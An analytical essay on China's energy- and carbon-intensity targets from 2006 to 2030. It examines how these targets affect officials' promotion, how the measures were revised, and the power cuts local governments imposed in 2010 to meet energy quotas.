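Su and Tao estimate that a work tie to Xi added about 11 percentage points to a provincial official's yearly chance of promotion. Choi, Givens and MacDonald compared ties to Jiang, Hu and Xi and found that only ties to Xi helped. Officials who had attended Xi's university, Tsinghua, were less likely to be promoted. Su and Tao's explanation is that Hu had studied there too, so many Tsinghua graduates in provincial posts were probably his allies.

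The data for these years are too thin to settle much about growth. Su and Tao find no significant effect, but their estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 8 for a province growing well above the average. Their data also end in 2020. The leadership insists that results matter. In June 2026 the *People's Daily* called performance assessment the "baton" of cadre management, meaning a conductor's baton. That is good evidence that the Party wants officials to believe results matter, but weaker evidence that it chooses them on that basis.

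### Earning promotion and blocking it

A pollution target can affect an official's career in two ways. Every further cut in pollution may improve the official's chances of promotion. Or the target may be only a minimum requirement, so that missing it rules the official out but beating it brings no advantage over others who met it.

A researcher who checks only whether officials with better results are promoted more often will find a link in both cases. Suppose 30 of 300 mayors will be promoted, and that 100 of the 300 miss a pollution target, 100 just meet it and 100 beat it easily.

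| Result | Promotions if the target earns promotion | Promotions if it only blocks promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mayors miss it | 5 | 0 |
| 100 just meet it | 10 | 15 |
| 100 beat it easily | 15 | 15 |

In both columns, mayors with better results have a better chance of promotion on average. A straight line fitted to the numbers is even steeper in the second column, where beating the target doesn't improve those chances further. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to compare the mayors who just met the target with those who beat it easily.

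The most direct evidence on a binding target comes from *Incentivizing China's Urban Mayors to Mitigate Pollution Externalities* (Zheng, Kahn and colleagues, 2013). The paper points to pressure from both the central government and the public as what pushes city leaders to deal with pollution, and it links cuts in energy intensity to a better chance of promotion for mayors. That link could appear because cuts earn promotion, but also because mayors who miss their targets are no longer considered for it.

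### What officials did about pollution targets

Officials responded once pollution affected their evaluations. In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide a main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied the effects using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that a policy affects more with the change in places that it affects less. They attribute both a significant fall in emissions and slower growth to the new criterion. Officials who gave up growth for cleaner air must have taken the target seriously, but they could have acted out of hope of promotion or fear of punishment.

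*Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off* gives a more favorable account of the trade-off between growth and environmental goals. It covers fine-particle pollution and growth targets in Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010. Ambitious growth targets tended to worsen air quality, but this conflict eased once cadre evaluations included environmental results, and the two goals even began to support each other. Both studies could be right, since this one measures growth targets and the other measures actual growth.

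*Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, by Cao, Weng and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence on whether officials meet targets in hope of promotion or in fear of punishment. It uses daily air readings from Chinese cities, which have had to reach a minimum number of days a year with acceptable air. Officials who fall short face severe punishment, but extra clean days bring no reward. If a city needs 290 such days and records the 290th on 10 December, its leaders can no longer be punished for missing that year's target. Air quality was significantly worse just after a city reached its minimum than just before. If every clean day had helped their careers, officials would have had no reason to ease off.

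They also found that air quality tended to improve in cities that could no longer meet the target because too few days were left. This is surprising, because under a strict pass mark officials have nothing more to gain once they have failed. Perhaps they expected their superiors to punish a bad miss more harshly than a narrow one, or wanted to show some effort before explaining themselves. Either way, a target that is formally pass or fail seems not to work strictly that way in practice.

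The energy results for 2006-2010 are consistent with this. Every province except Xinjiang met its target, most of them only barely, so the results gave little basis for choosing one candidate for promotion over another.

### What the personnel rules reward

The Party's rules also do more to punish failure than to reward success. Su and Tao point out that "achievement" is only one of five headings in an official's annual assessment, along with virtue, ability, diligence and integrity. Colleagues and subordinates grade the official under each heading after seeing a sheet of performance figures, but the scores for achievement don't appear on the final assessment form.

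A candidate cannot be considered for promotion if fewer than two-thirds of these voters rate them "excellent" or "competent". If more than a third choose "incompetent", the official may face demotion or dismissal. The benefits of a high rating are much less certain. Under rules from 2019, three "excellent" years in a row may give an official some preference over equally qualified candidates, but the separate regulations on promotion don't mention this. Officials in the Central Organization Department have admitted that they largely disregard assessment results when promoting provincial leaders.

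A score sheet from Laiwu, a district in Shandong, shows how this applies to energy and pollution. In 2017 the district scored its township leaders out of 1,000 points. Construction projects and attracting investment were worth 100 points each, while saving energy and protecting the environment were worth 40 together. But energy saving and cuts in major pollutants were also on the district's list of one-vote vetoes, along with workplace safety, food safety and deaths in large fires. The list had no economic indicators. Township leaders could therefore gain little by excelling on the environment but lose a lot by failing.

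*The psychology of local officials* (2018) describes how Chinese officials come to feel that they must avoid any error or failure, because their careers are tied so closely to numerical targets. This gives them a reason to meet their targets, but also a reason to hide it when they miss one.

Wiebe tested whether growth helped city leaders with good environmental records win promotion, even if it didn't help city leaders in general, and found that it did not. The evidence therefore supports treating environmental targets as a barrier to promotion, but it doesn't show that growth determines who is promoted among those who clear it. In the provinces, connections are a more likely explanation.

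The barrier also stops few people. In Gansu's annual assessment for 2021, only 1% of 2,038 leading officials were rated unqualified for their posts or for higher ones. A low failure rate could mean that the threat makes nearly everyone comply, that committees dislike failing colleagues, or that officials adjust their figures. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

A threat to block promotion also works only on officials who expect to be promoted. Kostka and Yu (2015) studied leading county cadres and found that few had much chance of reaching the top posts in their city. There are few such posts, age and education rules exclude some candidates, and others lack links to the provincial leaders who influence the choice. Kostka and Yu conclude that cadre evaluation may steer county officials less than researchers had assumed. A county secretary of 54 who expects to retire in the same post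 can still lose an award, a bonus or the job itself by failing a binding target, but she was unlikely to be promoted even without the veto.

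## How targets fare from one plan to the next

Most of the officials who took on the first energy-intensity target in 2006 had probably left those posts by the time it expired in 2010, but energy intensity remained a binding target for four plans, until 2025. Carbon intensity became a binding target in 2011 and still is. Between 2006 and 2025, the central government missed its energy target more often than it met it, and twice changed how it measured the result.

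### The record since 2006

The table below shows the national targets and the cuts China reported. The results for 2006-2010 come from Qiu's *China Unveils Green Targets*, and the energy result for 2011-2015 comes from Radio Free Asia's *Government Lowers Energy Efficiency Goals*. *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2016-2020. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, calculated the energy figure for 2021-2025 from annual statistics, in an article that Eco-Business also published as *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*.

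| Plan | Energy target | Energy cut reported | Carbon target | Carbon cut reported | Changes to the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006-2010 | 20% | 19.1% | None | – | Official figure for 2005-2009 rose from 14.38% to 15.6% during 2010 |
| 2011-2015 | 16% | 18.2% | 17% | About 20% | Large upward revision of past coal use in 2015 |
| 2016-2020 | 15% | 13.2% | 18% | 18.8% | – |
| 2021-2025 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 18% | 17.7% | New energy measure in 2023, new carbon measure in 2026 (the old one gives 12-13%) |
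| 2026-2030 | About 10%, not binding | – | 17% | – | – |

China missed the energy target in three of four plans. The first miss was narrow, and people soon forgot it. By 2021, Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can’t provide strong support* described the energy targets of the first two plans as "reached, if not surpassed". The provinces could hardly be blamed for the first miss, since all but Xinjiang had met their own targets, some of which were easier than the national one.

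The energy target has also fallen with every plan, after the one success as well as after the misses. In 2016 planners lowered it to 15%, although China had just beaten its previous target by more than two points and a ratchet would have raised it. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Radio Free Asia that the planners were being conservative because the economy was so uncertain.

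The reported cuts are less precise than they look. In March 2010, officials said that energy intensity had fallen 14.38% since 2005. Later that year Xie Zhenhua, a vice-minister at the NDRC, said the fall over the same four years was 15.6%. Critics who used China's own energy and GDP statistics got 8.2%. To reach its target, China needed a further cut in 2010 of about 5% by Xie's figure, which was possible, but almost 13% by the critics' figure. Levi concluded in *The Chinese Energy Intensity Circus* that the numbers had become "pretty meaningless".

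The reported percentage cuts in energy intensity are more reliable than the energy totals behind them. In 2015 the New York Times reported that officials had understated coal use by 17% for years. But if they understated energy use by the same proportion at the start and end of a plan, the percentage cut stays the same. The undercount exaggerates the cut only if that proportion grows during the plan. Even so, the percentages are probably not accurate enough to distinguish a 19.1% cut from a 20% one.

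### How an indicator survives

When energy intensity became a binding target in 2006, local governments had to find people to collect and check the figures. Song Ranping of the World Resources Institute told Dialogue Earth that provinces have since set up offices to audit the energy data that firms submit. He thought the system still had problems, but called it developed. The planners who wrote the 2011-2015 plan therefore inherited a working indicator, with staff, reporting procedures, a baseline and a place on officials' score sheets, and changing its target level was much easier than starting again with a different indicator.

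Carbon had none of this. Song said in 2021 that only cities with carbon trading had outside verification of their carbon data, and that the national greenhouse gas inventory was six years behind. Figures that late can't be used to score governors every year. The official measure of carbon intensity covered only emissions from burning fuel, which statisticians can estimate from energy data, so for its first fifteen years the carbon target depended largely on the energy system.

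Ji Zou of the Energy Foundation thought in 2021 that a full system for managing emissions would take another three to five years to build, which was about right. The government announced in 2024 that it would move from controlling energy to controlling carbon, and NDRC's annual report to the legislature, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), mentions trial carbon budgets during 2025. By February 2026, according to Li and colleagues, 30 provincial governments had put "dual carbon control" into the recommendations for their own five-year plans. Li (2026) reports in *China unveils plan for faster green transition* that Hu Wentao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expects the new targets to be passed down through the levels of government as the old ones were.

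International pledges also help to keep an indicator in the plans. Before China set its first five-year carbon target, it had pledged to cut carbon intensity by 40-45% from its 2005 level by 2020. It later pledged a cut of more than 65% by 2030. A government could quietly drop a domestic indicator, but it would have to explain to other countries why it had abandoned an international pledge.

Chapter 47 of the current outline, in the Chinese text from Xinhua, still calls for a cut in energy intensity of about 10% by 2030. IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026) lists this next to the 17% carbon target as though the two had equal standing, but only the carbon target is in the table of binding indicators. Energy saving does remain one of the lesser indicators in the new carbon assessment, so the offices that audit energy data still have work to do.

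### Targets or the economy?

An indicator can survive for twenty years without having had much effect. To find out why intensity fell, economists often begin with a decomposition, which splits the fall into a part due to changes in what the economy produces and a part due to changes in how efficiently it produces it. With just two sectors, heavy industry and everything else,

energy intensity = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂

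where s is a sector's share of GDP and e is the energy it uses per unit of output.

Suppose heavy industry begins with 40% of GDP and uses 2 tonnes of coal equivalent per 10,000 yuan of output, while the rest of the economy uses 0.5. Overall energy intensity is 1.1. Five years later, heavy industry has 35% of GDP and uses 1.6 tonnes, while the rest still uses 0.5. Intensity has fallen 19.5%, to 0.885. If each effect is calculated with the other factor held at the average of its first and last values, the change in structure (heavy industry's smaller share) accounts for 0.065 of the 0.215 drop, or 30%, and better efficiency accounts for 0.15, or 70%.

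The effect of the target is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which a decomposition can't show by itself. The 70% therefore can't be credited to the target and the 30% to the economy. A mayor who closes a cement kiln to meet a target changes the structure of the local economy, while a factory owner who buys a better furnace because coal has become expensive improves efficiency and would have done so without any target.

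How much the binding target achieved in 2006-2010 depends heavily on the comparison. Energy intensity fell by 19.1% in that period, less than the roughly 23% it fell every five years over the two decades before 2002, when there was no binding target. But intensity had been rising just before 2006, and compared with that rise, the turnaround was large. The second comparison seems fairer because it is closer in time, although the investment boom that had pushed intensity up might also have faded without the target.

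Another approach is to count the savings from particular programmes. China used 3.25 billion tonnes of coal equivalent in 2010. At 2005's energy intensity, the same GDP would have taken about 4.02 billion, so the fall in intensity saved roughly 770 million tonnes. The Top-1000 programme and the closure of outdated plants were together supposed to save 218 million tonnes. If they met those goals exactly, they account for a little over a quarter of the total. Some of those plants would have closed anyway, but the estimate also leaves out every other policy of the period. On this evidence, the first target had a real effect that did not depend only on luck with the economy.

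In later plans the economy seems to have mattered more. Energy intensity fell 5.6% in 2015, the biggest drop in over a decade, because GDP grew 6.9% while energy use grew only 0.9%. Analysts attributed much of the drop to a slump in heavy industry, where power use fell. Teng Fei, an energy economist at Tsinghua University, says the collapse in property investment reduced demand for steel and cement late in the 2021-2025 plan, which lowered carbon intensity.

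The economy has made targets harder to meet at some times and easier at others. When China missed its annual goals for 2023, the NDRC blamed rapid growth in energy use by industry and households, according to Engineering News' *China sets tougher energy efficiency goal after falling behind on 2025 targets*. The environment minister, Huang Runqiu, later blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions for slow progress on carbon. These explanations are reasonable, but by the same reasoning, a property slump should get some of the credit when emissions fall.

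Provincial leaders' results on intensity targets depend heavily on GDP growth, as well as on how well they restrain energy use and emissions. Li and colleagues calculated intensity for 30 provinces from an independent set of emissions data, so their results can differ from the official ones. In Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, both big coal producers, energy intensity rose between 2015 and 2020 because energy use grew quickly and GDP did not. By 2023, the same two provinces were doing well on their carbon-intensity targets for the next plan, even though their emissions were still growing fast, because their GDP was now growing fast too. Tianjin and Heilongjiang kept emissions growth fairly low in 2016-2020 but missed their carbon targets because their economies were weak.

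### Changing the measure

By the end of 2023, China was far behind on its 2021-2025 target of cutting energy intensity by 13.5%. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, two research groups, calculated that intensity had fallen by only 2% in three years. China would have to cut it by 6% in each of the remaining two years to meet the target.

That same year, regulators changed the measure of energy use to exclude non-fossil energy and fossil fuel used as a raw material, such as oil made into plastics. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 15 of them non-fossil. Five years later it uses 125, of which 27 are non-fossil, and its GDP has grown by 30%. Its energy intensity has fallen by 3.8% on the old measure and by 11.3% on the new one.

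There was a good argument for the change, and people had made it before the target was in trouble. Under the old measure, wind power counted against a province's energy allowance just as coal power did. In 2021 Yang Fuqiang, a researcher at Peking University, said that China should encourage renewables and restrict fossil fuels, coal above all. In the 2021-2025 plan, the government had also promised to concentrate energy controls on fossil fuels. But it changed the measure halfway through the plan and kept the 13.5% target, which it had chosen with the old measure in mind. Even with this change, the cuts reported for the five years came to only 12.2%.

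The revision of carbon intensity in early 2026 was larger. On the old measure, estimates of the cut for 2021-2025 range from 12% (Lauri Myllyvirta, speaking to Carbon Brief) to 13% (Dialogue Earth), against a target of 18%. The new plan put the cut at 17.7%. Teng explains that the earlier figures covered only emissions from energy, and the new ones also include industrial processes. Making cement, for example, releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from the fuel that heats the kiln.

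The government added cement to its measure of carbon emissions and applied the new measure to a period that was already over, in which the property slump had cut cement production. Myllyvirta calls the revision "opportunistic". However, the old measure was incomplete without cement, and the new one could make future targets harder to meet, because a recovery in construction would now raise measured emissions.

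Including industrial processes also seems too small a change to explain the new figure. Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, add up the annual reports and get a cut of 12.4%, which implies that emissions rose by 13% over the five years, while a cut of 17.7% implies a rise of only 6%. They say that adding industrial emissions cannot account for the whole difference, and a rough calculation supports them. If energy emissions were 100 in 2020 and industrial processes added another 10, energy emissions then rose to 113. For the total to rise by only 6%, from 110 to about 117, process emissions must have fallen from 10 to about 4. A drop of some 60% is hard to believe, even in a property slump. Either process emissions were a much larger share of the total than assumed here, or statisticians also revised something else.

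The revision also brings the promise to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% from its 2005 level by 2030 back within reach. Carbon Brief reports that on the old measure, China would have needed a 23% cut in 2026-2030 to keep it. That figure and the 12% cut imply that carbon intensity in 2020 was about 52% of its 2005 level. If it then fell by 17.7% and falls by another 17%, the total cut since 2005 will be almost exactly 65%. This is only a rough check because it mixes the two measures, but it suggests how planners could have arrived at 17%. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute sees the target as a "quiet recalibration" that shows how difficult the original goal had become.

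The third change was to drop energy intensity from the binding targets in 2026. Guangxi, in the south, shows why many experts wanted this. It missed its energy target for 2016-2020, but by 2020 it got 26% of its energy from non-fossil sources, compared with 15.9% nationally, and its energy emissions had fallen by 2% while most provinces' had risen. Liaoning, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Hebei did the reverse, meeting their energy targets but missing their carbon ones. If the aim is to cut emissions, the energy target was a misleading measure of how these provinces performed. Hu Wentao adds that energy controls don't fully distinguish clean energy from fossil fuels and can lead officials to treat both alike.

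However, the amount of energy China uses still matters even when that energy is clean. Li and colleagues support the move to carbon targets, but note that a smaller energy system is easier to convert. China's electricity use has grown faster than its GDP for five years running. Teng wants to hold that growth below 4% a year, so that new renewables could cover most of it, and complains that people rarely discuss demand. Local leaders have less reason to discuss it without a binding energy target. Some of the pressure to change the targets came from provinces that had missed them. In 2021 an expert told *China Energy News* that this was no reason to change the targets, because those provinces had exactly the problems the controls were meant to fix.

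Each of the three changes can be defended on technical grounds, but each came after China had fallen behind on the old measure and made the government's position easier. The central government could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the old and new figures side by side, or by waiting for the next plan before judging anyone on the new ones.

### What a 17% cut allows

Total emissions are GDP multiplied by carbon intensity. If GDP grows by 4.5% a year for five years, it ends at 1.246 times its starting level (1.045⁵). A 17% cut leaves carbon intensity at 0.83 times its starting level. Multiplying 1.246 by 0.83 gives 1.034, so emissions can rise by 3.4% with the target exactly met. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* also puts the figure at roughly 3%.

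| GDP growth per year | Change in emissions with a 17% cut | Cut needed to keep emissions level |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | -3.8% | 13.7% |
| 4% | +1.0% | 17.8% |
| 4.5% | +3.4% | 19.8% |
| 5% | +5.9% | 21.6% |

A 20% target would therefore have been enough to keep emissions flat if the economy grew at the lower end of the government's target for 2026. Assuming growth of 5%, the 23% cut that the old measure required would have reduced emissions by about 2%.

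Teng defends the decision not to set a cap in the plan. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes the economy about 5% larger after five years, which he equates to 600-700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A cap set for 4% growth could hold back an economy growing at 5%, while a cap set for 5% would require very little if growth were 4%. He says rich countries find caps easier because their growth is slower and steadier. He also treats 17% as a minimum, and emissions may well be lower than it requires. Analysis for Carbon Brief found that emissions were flat or falling from March 2024.

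China has promised that its total emissions will peak before 2030, but an intensity target doesn't limit total emissions. Provinces are now assessed on their total emissions, so the central government has accepted that local leaders can work to a target for the total, even though the plan doesn't set one for the country.

It is too early to say whether the new target will be met. A 17% cut over five years requires a cut of about 3.7% a year, and the government set a goal of 3.8% for 2026. Song Xiaoyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that carbon intensity fell more slowly in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. He cites disrupted hydropower and heat that made solar panels less efficient, both of which meant that coal plants had to generate more electricity.

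### Three or four years in post

Most city and county leaders hold a post for three or four years, so they never serve through a whole five-year plan. If every posting lasted exactly four years and began at a random point in the planning cycle, each plan would have at least two leaders in any one place, and a quarter of plans would have three. The leader in office on the plan's last day would have been there for two years on average. With three-year postings, that average would fall to 18 months, and two-thirds of plans would have three leaders. These figures are only a guide, because real reshuffles tend to bunch around Party congresses, but the person who answers for a five-year result has usually governed for less than half of that time.

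This makes it easy for leaders to leave problems to their successors. If a county must cut carbon intensity by 17% in five years, and its leader cuts it by 2% a year for the first three and then leaves, her successor would have to cut it by about 6% in each of the last two years to meet the target. The national government was in much the same position on energy at the end of 2023.

Annual targets reduce the problem, because the official would have missed hers three times. But they also shorten the period that matters to her. An annual target gives her more reason to slow down a few factories in December instead of refitting a power station, which costs money now and saves coal in three years.

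National results have tended to start slowly and speed up. Energy intensity fell by 2.0% in 2011, 3.6% in 2012, 3.7% in 2013, 4.8% in 2014 and 5.6% in 2015. The previous plan also began with a weak year, a cut of 1.23%, and most of the cut reported for 2021-2025 came in the last two years. Radio Free Asia noted in 2016 that gains also tended to shrink once a big goal had passed. We would expect this pattern if officials were working to a deadline. But new equipment also takes time to install, the industrial slump helped in 2015, and the new measure probably made results at the end of the 2021-2025 plan look better. The pattern fits the idea that a target mainly moves the deadline, but doesn't prove it.

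Targets do seem likely to make people plan further ahead if they stay in their jobs. A county leader will be gone in four years, but the engineers in the energy bureau and the managers of the local steelworks may not be. After four plans in a row with energy targets, a steelworks manager choosing a furnace that will run for twenty years had good reason to expect a fifth. For such people, whether the indicator will still be there in the next plan and the one after matters more than how ambitious this plan's number is. Even sensible changes of definition therefore have a drawback, because they make it harder to guess what will count in ten years' time.

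### Who holds the centre to its targets

Under the 2026 rules, a province that misses its carbon-intensity target by 0.3 percentage points is rated unqualified. The central government missed its own carbon target for 2021-2025 by 0.3 points on the new measure and by five or six points on the old one. The outline of the next plan states that the main goals and tasks of 2021-2025 were successfully completed, and the NDRC told the legislature much the same.

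Formally, the centre answers to the legislature, which receives the evaluations of each plan and votes on any change to it. Under the outline, auditors and discipline inspectors also help with supervision, and progress is to be published. But the Party leadership approves the targets, oversees the officials who measure the results and controls what reaches the legislature, and no higher body can give it a poor evaluation. A change in statistical method can also ease a target as much as lowering the number would, without changing the plan's text.

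Outside scrutiny imposes some discipline. Myllyvirta and Schäpe could challenge the 17.7% figure because China had published annual figures that anyone could add up. Levi argued in 2010 that the constant revisions showed the need for an international review of countries' claims. Other governments can judge China against its pledges, but they can do little more than complain. Scrutiny also depends on what China chooses to publish and promise. According to Radio Free Asia, China's annual reports had begun to leave out important details by 2016. Its climate pledge for 2035 contains no carbon-intensity target.

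Planners need some freedom to revise targets because they set them five years ahead, for an economy that no one can forecast well. Provinces that must meet a bad target whatever the consequences can do real harm, as the power cuts of 2010 and 2021 showed. If the central government could never correct its mistakes, people who had no part in making them would suffer.

But local leaders can see when the centre makes a target easier, and may conclude that lobbying for a rule change takes less effort than cutting emissions. Several provinces had lobbied this way before the first redefinition. After struggling with their targets for 2016-2020, they proposed that energy used by centrally planned projects "in the national interest" should no longer count against their quotas.

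## Power cuts to meet energy quotas in 2010 and 2021

A local leader who is about to miss an energy target can cut off electricity within hours, while getting the target changed can take years of lobbying. Local governments cut power on a large scale in 2010, as the first binding energy target expired, and again in 2021, when warnings from the central planners coincided with a coal shortage.

### The shortfall before the 2010 deadline

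By the end of 2009, energy intensity had fallen 15.6% from its 2005 level, on the revised official figures. The government's 4 trillion yuan stimulus in response to the global financial crisis then set off a construction boom that needed a lot of steel and cement. Intensity rose 3.2% in the first quarter of 2010 (energia.gr, *China energy intensity rises 0.09% in 1st half*) and 0.09% over the first half as a whole (Xinhua, *China's H1 energy use per unit of GDP rises 0.09%*, 2010). To reach the 20% target, it had to fall by 5.2% over the full year (Zhengzhou Evening News, September 2010).

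The central government had started to react in May by raising power prices for some industrial users and scrapping export rebates for hundreds of products. Premier Wen Jiabao promised to use an "iron hand". In August the industry ministry ordered 2,087 steel, cement and other plants to close by the end of September, though Dialogue Earth's *Too much, too late* reports media suspicions that many of the listed firms had gone out of business long before. The cabinet also sent inspectors to 18 provinces.

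Local governments began rationing power to factories, starting over the summer in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, two of the most industrial provinces. Changzhou, in Jiangsu, made thousands of factories close for five days after every nine they worked, according to The Wall Street Journal's *China's Energy Goals Prompt Scramble* (2010). Officials in Anhui closed more than 500 factories across eight cities, and The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* mentions a plant that got two days' notice of a month-long closure. In Guangxi, the Liuzhou steelworks stopped several lines on 2 September and expected to lose 300,000 tonnes of output, as China Daily (2010) reported.

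Hebei, the steel province around Beijing, made the deepest cuts. Officials cut off power to plants in Wu'an for 20 days and told 30 mills in Tangshan to halve their output, according to Lelyveld's *China Cuts to Save Energy*. Steel Times International's *China power cuts continue* reports that the province produced 8.4 million tonnes of crude steel in September, 34.8% less than a year earlier. National output fell 5.9%, and an analyst quoted in Interfax's *China's daily crude steel output continues to slide* (2010) called the drop a direct result of the energy policy.

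The energy target may not have been the only motive. Andy Rothman, a strategist at the brokerage CLSA, told The Wall Street Journal that the central government had long wanted to get rid of small steel mills. He noted that aluminium smelters, which typically use even more electricity, were still running in early September. By October, Henan was cutting power to its metal smelters too.

### Anping county

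Anping, a county in the Hebei city of Hengshui, mainly makes wire mesh. Its target for 2010 was a 6.6% cut, and it had achieved 0.9% in the first half of the year. Shanghai Daily's *Big power cuts ordered*, which follows a report in the Beijing Times, and The Diplomat both describe these figures as cuts in energy use. They were more likely cuts in energy intensity, which the national target measured.

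The county responded by cutting off power to each area in turn for 22 hours every three days, from nine in the evening until seven the next evening. The cuts were to continue until the end of the year, and they covered homes, shops and schools as well as factories. Traffic lights went out unless they ran on solar power. A doctor at the People's Hospital said the hospital had been told to expect a 14-hour cut every four days, which the authorities later changed to every two days. Without electricity for the water pumps, people could not flush their toilets.

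The county needed to save energy quickly, and it spread the power cuts over everyone, which hurt its largest users, the wire-mesh firms, less than singling them out would have. Dialogue Earth's article argues that targeting those firms would have devastated local jobs and tax revenue.

The county dropped the plan after it drew publicity. On 6 September the NDRC published a rebuke on its website, and the provincial government ordered Anping to restore power to homes. Three days later the county announced at a press conference that it was stopping the cuts. Watts's *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* reports that the county apologised to residents and that its deputy head, Shi Yuehui, admitted the plan had been simple-minded. Accounts differ on how long the blackouts had lasted. Shanghai Daily's *Energy measures spark controversy* says three days, AP's *China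 Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets* says two weeks, and Watts dates the start to August.

The reversal was only partial. Dialogue Earth describes an amended order that spared homes, hospitals and traffic lights, but not factories. The energy target had not changed. Later in September, Zaoqiang, another county in Hengshui, limited homes and factories to four hours of electricity a day, from six to ten in the evening. Hengshui's mayor had asked officials to meet the targets "by any means, even at the cost of economic development". The premier also said that month that China would reach its goal "even if it means losing GDP growth".

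Shanghai Daily's *Ministry forbids power cut as bureaucrats try to meet energy target* reports that, after the news from Zaoqiang, a spokesman for the industry ministry said such cuts were "never allowed". In October, Xie Zhenhua of the NDRC said six or seven provinces were still doing wrong. Late in the year, some cities in Shanxi, Hebei, Henan and Zhejiang cut off both power and heating, according to *Save energy for better future* (Wang, 2011). Local officials had been told both to meet the energy target and to leave residents alone, but only the target counted in their evaluations.

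### The arithmetic of a deadline

A poor first half makes an annual goal much harder to reach. Suppose that Anping's energy intensity in 2009 was 100 throughout the year, and that it produced the same output in each half of 2010. A 6.6% cut means an average of 93.4 over the year. The first half came in at 99.1, so the second half, x, has to satisfy

(99.1 + x) / 2 = 93.4

which gives 87.7, a fall of 12.3%. If July and August went no better than the first six months, the remaining four months would need a fall of 18%.

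The table uses the same calculation for Zhejiang and the whole country. Zhejiang's goal comes from AP, and its first-half result comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on Energy Consumption per Unit of GDP by Region* (2010).

| | Change needed in 2010 | First half | Needed in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anping | -6.6% | -0.9% | -12.3% |
| Zhejiang | -3.2% | -0.97% | -5.4% |
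| China | -5.2% | +0.09% | -10.5% |

Better furnaces or a refitted power station can cut energy intensity by this much, but not in four months. Cutting off power works immediately, and homes are an attractive place to do it because a family's losses, such as spoiled food and an evening without television, barely affect GDP.

The table uses a hypothetical county that consumes 100 units of energy and has a GDP of 100. Its factories use 90 units of energy and produce 60 of the GDP. Homes use the other 10 units. Farms and services produce the other 40 of GDP and use negligible energy. A power cut of 22 hours in every 72 removes about 30% of the electricity supply, and the table assumes that energy use and factory output fall by the same proportion.

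| Who loses 30% | Energy | GDP | Energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes only | 97 | 100 | -3.0% |
| Factories only | 73 | 82 | -11.0% |
| Both | 70 | 82 | -14.6% |

Cutting off power to the homes improves the ratio by 3% without reducing GDP. To get the same 3% from factories alone, the county would have to cut their production by more than 9% and lose almost 6% of its GDP. Cutting off households therefore sacrifices the least growth, which matters to officials judged on growth as well as energy.

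Power cuts also have only a small effect. In this example, even cutting everyone by 30% falls short of the 18% needed over the last four months. Anping's officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They told reporters that the blackouts would not be enough to meet the quota and that they were considering a new plan.

### Generators, missed orders and a weak 2011

The savings in the table also assume that people wait for the power to return. Han Hongmai, who managed a wire company in Anping, told AP that it couldn't meet the deadlines for some orders and would have to pay penalties. The company then bought its own generator. A shop in the county did good business selling diesel generators to local factories. A small diesel generator is likely to be dirtier and less efficient than a power station, so a factory that switched to one may have used more energy than before, and the county's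 figures would have improved only if nobody counted the diesel.

Steel mills in Hebei also complained to Reuters that local authorities gave them a day's notice to shut down completely (carried by Eco-Business as *China won't repeat errors in 2015 emissions goals*). The Zhengzhou Evening News said it was unfair to cut power to firms that had already invested in efficient equipment along with those that hadn't. It also warned of corruption, because officials were deciding who got electricity without any published standard. Abroad, Levi worried that people would come to associate saving energy with climbing thirty floors to their apartments when the lifts stopped.

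Many of the shutdowns were brief. Daily steel output fell 9% between early and mid-September, then rose 8.5% in the last ten days of the month as mills in northern Hebei restarted, according to China Daily (2010). Henan restored power to its smelters in November. By mid-December the province had a real power shortage of nearly 4 gigawatts, more than a tenth of expected peak demand, according to China Daily's *Henan province faces 4 gW power shortage* (2010).

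Energy intensity fell by about 4% over 2010 as a whole, which implies, by the same arithmetic as before, a fall of roughly 8% in the second half. That was a sharp turnaround, but short of the 10.5% that the target required.

Wen Bo of the group Pacific Environment had predicted that energy use would rebound once the new plan began. Energy intensity kept falling in 2011, but by only 2%, against a goal of 3.5%. Radio Free Asia's *China's Coal Use Soars* reports that GDP grew by 9.2%, energy use by 7% and coal use by 9.7%. Energy-intensive industries had recovered by the spring and made that year's power shortage worse, according to China Daily's *Production battles against the dark ages* (2011).

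The 2010 rush may explain part of the weak result in 2011. If temporary shutdowns pushed energy intensity in 2010 to 1% below where it would otherwise have been, an underlying improvement of 3% in 2011 would show up as 2%. But there were other reasons. Lan and Zhu (2012) report in *China falls short in slashing energy use* that Zhang Ping, the head of the NDRC, blamed a drought that reduced hydropower and forced power companies to burn more coal. The stimulus was also still supporting heavy industry. When construction slowed in 2012, intensity fell by 3.6%, according to Rhodium Group's *China's 2012 Energy Report Card*. The figures are consistent with officials having improved the 2010 result at the expense of 2011's, but we can't tell from them by how much.

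### Whether the rush proves the target had force

Local governments evidently felt bound by the energy target, since they accepted embarrassment in the national press to meet it. For years their superiors had judged them mainly on growth and jobs, and the central government had struggled to get them to take environmental rules seriously. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the energy target was starting to have an effect partly because it now counted in annual reviews. Even the Zhengzhou Evening News, which disliked the cuts, saw them as evidence of the state's determination to change the structure of the economy. Philip Andrews-Speed, then an energy specialist at the University of Dundee, thought that officials deserved congratulations for the effort whether or not they reached the target, but that switching off traffic lights undermined the government's credibility.

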